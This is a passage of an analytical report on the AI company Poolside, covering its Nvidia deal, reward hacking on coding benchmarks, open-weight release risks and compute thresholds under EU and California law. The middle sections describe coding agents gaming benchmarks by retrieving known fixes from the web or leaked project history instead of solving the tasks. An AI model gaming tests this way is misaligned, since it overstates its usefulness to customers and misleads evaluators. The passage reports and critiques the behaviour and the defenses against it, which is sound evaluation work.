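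Critics object that such deals give a buyer most of what it would get from a merger without the usual review. In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust agencies of most large mergers in advance so that the agencies can challenge them. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) said in March that the Groq deal was part of a growing trend of "reverse acquihiring", and that senators were concerned the strategy was designed to avoid this review. The senators had asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice to investigate. The agencies can still examine such deals under antitrust law, but the deals are hard to undo once the staff have moved.

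The senators were writing about Groq five months before the Poolside agreement. Their argument applies at least as well to Poolside, which was competing directly with Nvidia in open-weight models. Forkast calls the pattern "consolidation without acquisition". That description is awkward for Kant, who has warned of an oligopoly in AI.

A reasonable defense of the deal is that Poolside had concluded it could not afford to keep competing, so blocking the deal might not have preserved a competitor for long. The non-exclusive license also leaves the Model Factory available to other developers. But they would get less value from it without people who know how to run and improve it, and nearly all of those people had offers from Nvidia.

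### What is left of Poolside

Poolside still has its three founders, its software, its released models and $1 billion from Nvidia. At the price of the lost cluster, that money would buy 20,000 GB300s, the upper end of the founders' estimate of what they needed to rival the best models of 2026. They estimated that they would need far more for 2027, and they would first have to rebuild the technical team.

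It is unclear how many of the 109 accepted Nvidia's offer, or whether anyone will finish the larger Laguna M that Poolside was training in July. Poolside's website still offered models to government agencies in late November. Some customers had found the company's support lacking even before the deal.

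## Safety: cheating on tests, open weights and public commitments

The safety problem that Poolside has documented best is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward or pass the test without doing the intended task. During a training run in 2026, an agent's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of tasks from real software projects, rose by about 20% over a weekend because the agent had learned to cheat. For comparison, Laguna M.1's published score on that benchmark rose by about 5% between April and May.

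Poolside wrote about the episode in a post called *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. In its technical report, Poolside said that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating to some degree. Three of the four, including SWE-Bench Pro, draw their tasks from problems that programmers solved long ago in public projects, so an agent could sometimes find a solution by searching the web or by reading project history that the benchmark's creators had left in the container.

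Poolside removed the leaked history from the affected tasks and sent its corrections to the benchmarks' maintainers. It also built an AI judge to look for these ways of cheating and ran it on every M.1 and XS.2 evaluation in the report. After the judge and human reviewers checked the runs, Poolside reported no significant cheating. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Poolside designed the judge to catch strategies the company already knew about, and AI judges tend to miss more cheating when the codebase is complex.

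Poolside also listed many of the benchmark tasks it had altered for other reasons. One task had rejected valid solutions because of an extra file. A developer that alters the tests it is scored on invites suspicion, so the list is useful to anyone who wants to check the scores.

### Why a test-based reward invites cheating

Poolside's main training reward depends on whether the agent's code passes hidden tests, not on how the agent arrived at that code. An agent that spends an hour debugging and one that copies the historical fix both score 1, so training reinforces both behaviors.

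Suppose debugging works 30% of the time and copying an existing fix works 90% of the time. Copying then earns three times as much reward on average, so training pushes the model towards it. Hiding the tests does not help, because the copied fix is correct and will pass them. Many of Poolside's training tasks also come from old public commits, so the model can copy those fixes too unless someone removes them.

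Copying an old fix does little harm in itself, but a customer's new bug has no published fix to copy. A score earned by copying therefore overstates how useful the agent will be. The same pressure to score well can also teach an agent to pass a check while leaving the software broken.

Poolside also reports that RL tends to make models forget to follow instructions unless they are specifically trained to do so. Customers may, for example, tell an agent which tools it must not use or what format its output must take. In more than half of Poolside's agent tasks, the model earned no reward because it broke such a rule before Poolside had evaluated any of its code.

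Poolside responded by adding made-up rules to its training examples and building another AI judge to score whether the model obeyed them. In its experiments, this data improved both the model's obedience and the share of coding tasks it solved. Poolside presents this as work on quality, but it is also practical safety work, since an agent that ignores a ban on a tool could do damage inside a customer's systems.

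### Cursor found the same problem

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, found cheating in a leading model and in its own. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks, without telling it which had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

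Cursor then removed the project history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point. OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newest Anthropic ones, so more capable models do not always cheat more.

Even without looking up answers, the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of the problems where it had done so. If 63% of its successes came from retrieval, those account for about 55 of its 87 points, but it lost only 14 points when Cursor closed off the answers. The cheating inflated the score substantially, but the model still scored about 73 without it. Hyrax, a software vendor, therefore overstated the problem when it concluded in *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) that companies choosing tools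 by this score "bought lookup speed, not reasoning".

In Cursor's audit, Opus looked up the answer on the web in 57% of attempts and searched the project history in 9%. Removing the history, one of Poolside's fixes, would therefore not have stopped the more common way of cheating. The remedy Poolside describes for web searches is its judge, which detects cheating afterward but does not prevent it.

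Switching to a newer benchmark doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended SWE-Bench Pro as an interim replacement for the older test, whose problems had leaked into training data. SWE-Bench Pro then turned out to have leaks too, but these occurred while the agent was working. NIST, the American standards agency, calls this "solution contamination" and notes that internet access is a common cause.

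Poolside went further with Laguna S 2.1 in July 2026, publishing the full trajectory of every trial in its final evaluation set. Outsiders can therefore read what the agent did instead of relying on Poolside's judge. This is one of the company's most useful contributions to safety. Readers cannot check rivals' scores this way, and some of those scores may include retrieved answers, which would make Laguna look worse by comparison.

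### Why Poolside releases its weights

Poolside was not always an open developer. Kant told Latent Space that after founding the company, he and Warner hardly considered openness until they returned to the question at the start of 2026. They worried that a handful of companies would end up creating all of the world's AI. Kant said he would prefer a world with 100 foundation-model companies to one with five, even if Poolside were one of the five. Publishing weights and research was a way for a small company to help create such a world.

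He acknowledged that Poolside could make this choice because it was behind. If it had been at the frontier, he said, too much capital and too many expectations would have kept it from changing course. The commitment is therefore largely untested, since Poolside would face the same pressures if it caught up. He also admitted that Poolside did not yet know how to build a business around open models.

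Some of Poolside's reasons for releasing open weights were more commercial. In April, it wrote that the West needed strong open-weight models, and that the fastest way to improve its own models was to have outsiders build on and evaluate them. Warner made the same argument in a July press release, which appears in AI Magazine's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1, the West’s most capable open-weight model*. The argument also suits Poolside's defense customers.

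The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1* repeats Poolside's claim that no Western laboratory had released an open model of this size for 11 months. The claim seems to conflict with the company's own leaderboard, which includes two Western models of almost the same size, Nemotron 3 Super and Mistral Small 4.

Poolside released the weights of XS.2 in April under Apache 2.0, a license that allows commercial use. It initially offered the larger M.1 only as a service, according to Kant and Warner's *Introducing Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1*. M.1's weights followed in June, as Poolside "made open releases its default", according to *Laguna M.1* by LabIndex, a third-party index of AI models. S 2.1 had open weights from the first day, under the OpenMDW-1.1 license.

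### The case against releasing them

A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model, but it can do none of these things once people have downloaded the weights. One of the Latent Space hosts raised this with Kant, arguing that it is better to be too cautious at first and relax later, because a release cannot be undone.

Safeguards in the weights are also weak. Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and someone with the weights can undo this with further training. Poolside encourages people to fine-tune its models, mostly for good reasons, and cannot choose who does it. It has also released the base version of M.1, which predates the training stages where developers normally add refusals.

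Laguna S 2.1 probably adds little risk beyond that of models already available. By Poolside's own figures, larger open models such as Kimi K3 are better at command-line work, so a well-funded attacker would gain little from S 2.1. An attacker with less money might gain more. Poolside advertises S 2.1 as suitable for complex work on local machines, where nobody else can see what it is doing. The argument that the added risk is small also becomes weaker with each more capable release, and Poolside cannot take back a model it has misjudged.

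### Kant on risk and regulation

In the same interview, Kant said he wants to separate misuse, which he regards as a practical problem for governments, from doomsday scenarios, which he says nobody can predict.

The distinction is useful for writing laws, which have to define the harm they address. But uncertainty about a disaster is not a good reason to ignore it, and the two risks are not entirely separate. Nobody was misusing Poolside's agent when it began looking up answers. It did so because training rewarded something slightly different from what its developers wanted. Many safety researchers worry about the same failure in much more capable systems.

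Kant argued that it is dangerous for a company to make decisions about powerful AI unilaterally, because that concentrates power in a few people with limited checks on them. He would leave more of these decisions to democratic governments, even when he disagrees with the result. He thought the work of safety institutes and better evaluations were probably the right direction. He also objected to AI companies forbidding customers to use their models to build competing ones. He said companies have the right to do this, but that it is "wild" that people accept it.

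But releasing weights is itself a unilateral decision. Poolside decided for everyone that its models were safe enough to publish, and no later vote can undo the release. A company that wants governments to have the final say has a reason to keep its most capable models under its control until governments have decided. Kant could fairly respond that withholding models is also a unilateral choice and leaves the existing leaders in charge, although withholding is easier to reverse.

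He thought that no open model was yet capable enough to need restrictions, and that imposing them now would hurt innovation. He pointed out that people had feared misuse since GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full. But he called it irresponsible to insist that everything could stay open forever, and said there must be some point at which his view would change. Poolside might then train a model differently or release a restricted version.

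The GPT-2 example shows that early fears can be wrong, but it is weak evidence about agents that can work on software for hours. More importantly, Kant did not say what would change his mind, beyond "real world scenarios" that called for more care. If that means waiting for actual harm, the weights that caused it will already be public. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to define in advance which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Setting such limits would make Kant's position much stronger, because others could check whether Poolside kept to them.

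Kant would prefer international agreement on particular capabilities to a blanket rule on whether models may be open. That is a sensible aim, but it is hard to achieve with a coding model, because the skill that lets an agent find and repair a security flaw also helps it find one to attack. Even if a developer removes a dangerous ability before publishing the weights, someone else may be able to train it back in.

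His last argument was that regulation could leave only two or three companies able to build advanced AI. He compared it to bans on cigarette advertising, which he supports but says protected established brands from new competitors. He called this "a self-serving comment because I'm not at the frontier yet", adding that it applied to everyone in the field. Fixed compliance costs do burden small companies more, but lawmakers can exempt them. The European Union and California already do so in part, by reserving their strictest rules for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

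### Where Laguna stands under the law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Releasing the weights openly does not exempt the developer from these duties. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

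A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. Two come from running the model on the token, and about four from working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For M.1, with 23.4 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion tokens, this gives:

$$6 \times (23.4 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.2 \times 10^{24}$$

Training time gives another way to estimate the compute used to train S 2.1. Poolside's press release says training took less than four weeks on 4,000 H200 chips. Each chip can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision. The estimate below assumes that the chips ran at 40% of that speed for the full four weeks.

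| Model | Estimated training compute | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna XS.2 | 5.4 × 10²³ | 5% | 0.5% |
| Laguna M.1 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 42% | 4% |
| Laguna S 2.1 | about 3.8 × 10²⁴ | about 38% | about 4% |

The figures for XS.2 and M.1 leave out the later training stages. The imitation stages add less than 1%. RL adds more, but it would have to use more compute than M.1's first stage to push that model over the EU threshold. The Laguna models released so far are therefore very likely below both limits. In the EU, developers of smaller open models must still, among other things, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

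These results weaken Kant's argument about oligopoly, at least for these two laws, whose strictest rules do not reach a developer of Poolside's current size. The laws' fixed compute threshold is also a weakness, because it will miss increasingly capable models as developers get more ability out of less compute. S 2.1, for example, outscored DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, which uses six times as many parameters per token, on most of the benchmarks where both had scores.

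### What Poolside publishes about safety

The law requires so little that most of what Poolside tells the public about safety is voluntary. Its technical report is unusually open about how the company built the models. The report has a section on reward hacking but none on misuse. Its evaluations cover general knowledge, mathematics and coding, but not how the models respond to harmful requests or how much they could help an attacker.

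The S 2.1 announcement has a section on limitations, but its six headline benchmarks all measure how well the model works with code and tools. The evaluation notes in NVIDIA's *Laguna XS 2.1*, a page for developers who use that model through Nvidia, likewise list four coding benchmarks. Strikingly, the founders' two essays on the path to AGI (AI at human level or above) discuss neither the risks of AI nor alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

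Poolside may well do more testing in private, since its defense customers have obvious reasons to ask for security testing and might not want the results published. But the people who download Laguna cannot rely on tests they have not seen. Publishing even a basic assessment of cyberattack capabilities with each release would help them and give Kant evidence for his claim that current open models need no restrictions.

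The case for publishing one is stronger for the larger Laguna M that Poolside was training in July. Kant said the run would take 39 days. If Poolside used its full cluster of about 10,000 chips at 40% of their top speed, the run would take about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, enough to cross the EU threshold. With the 6,144 chips it used for the first M.1, it would take about $8 \times 10^{24}$, just below the threshold. If Poolside finishes the model and offers it in Europe, it may have to assess the model's risks whether or not it publishes the weights.
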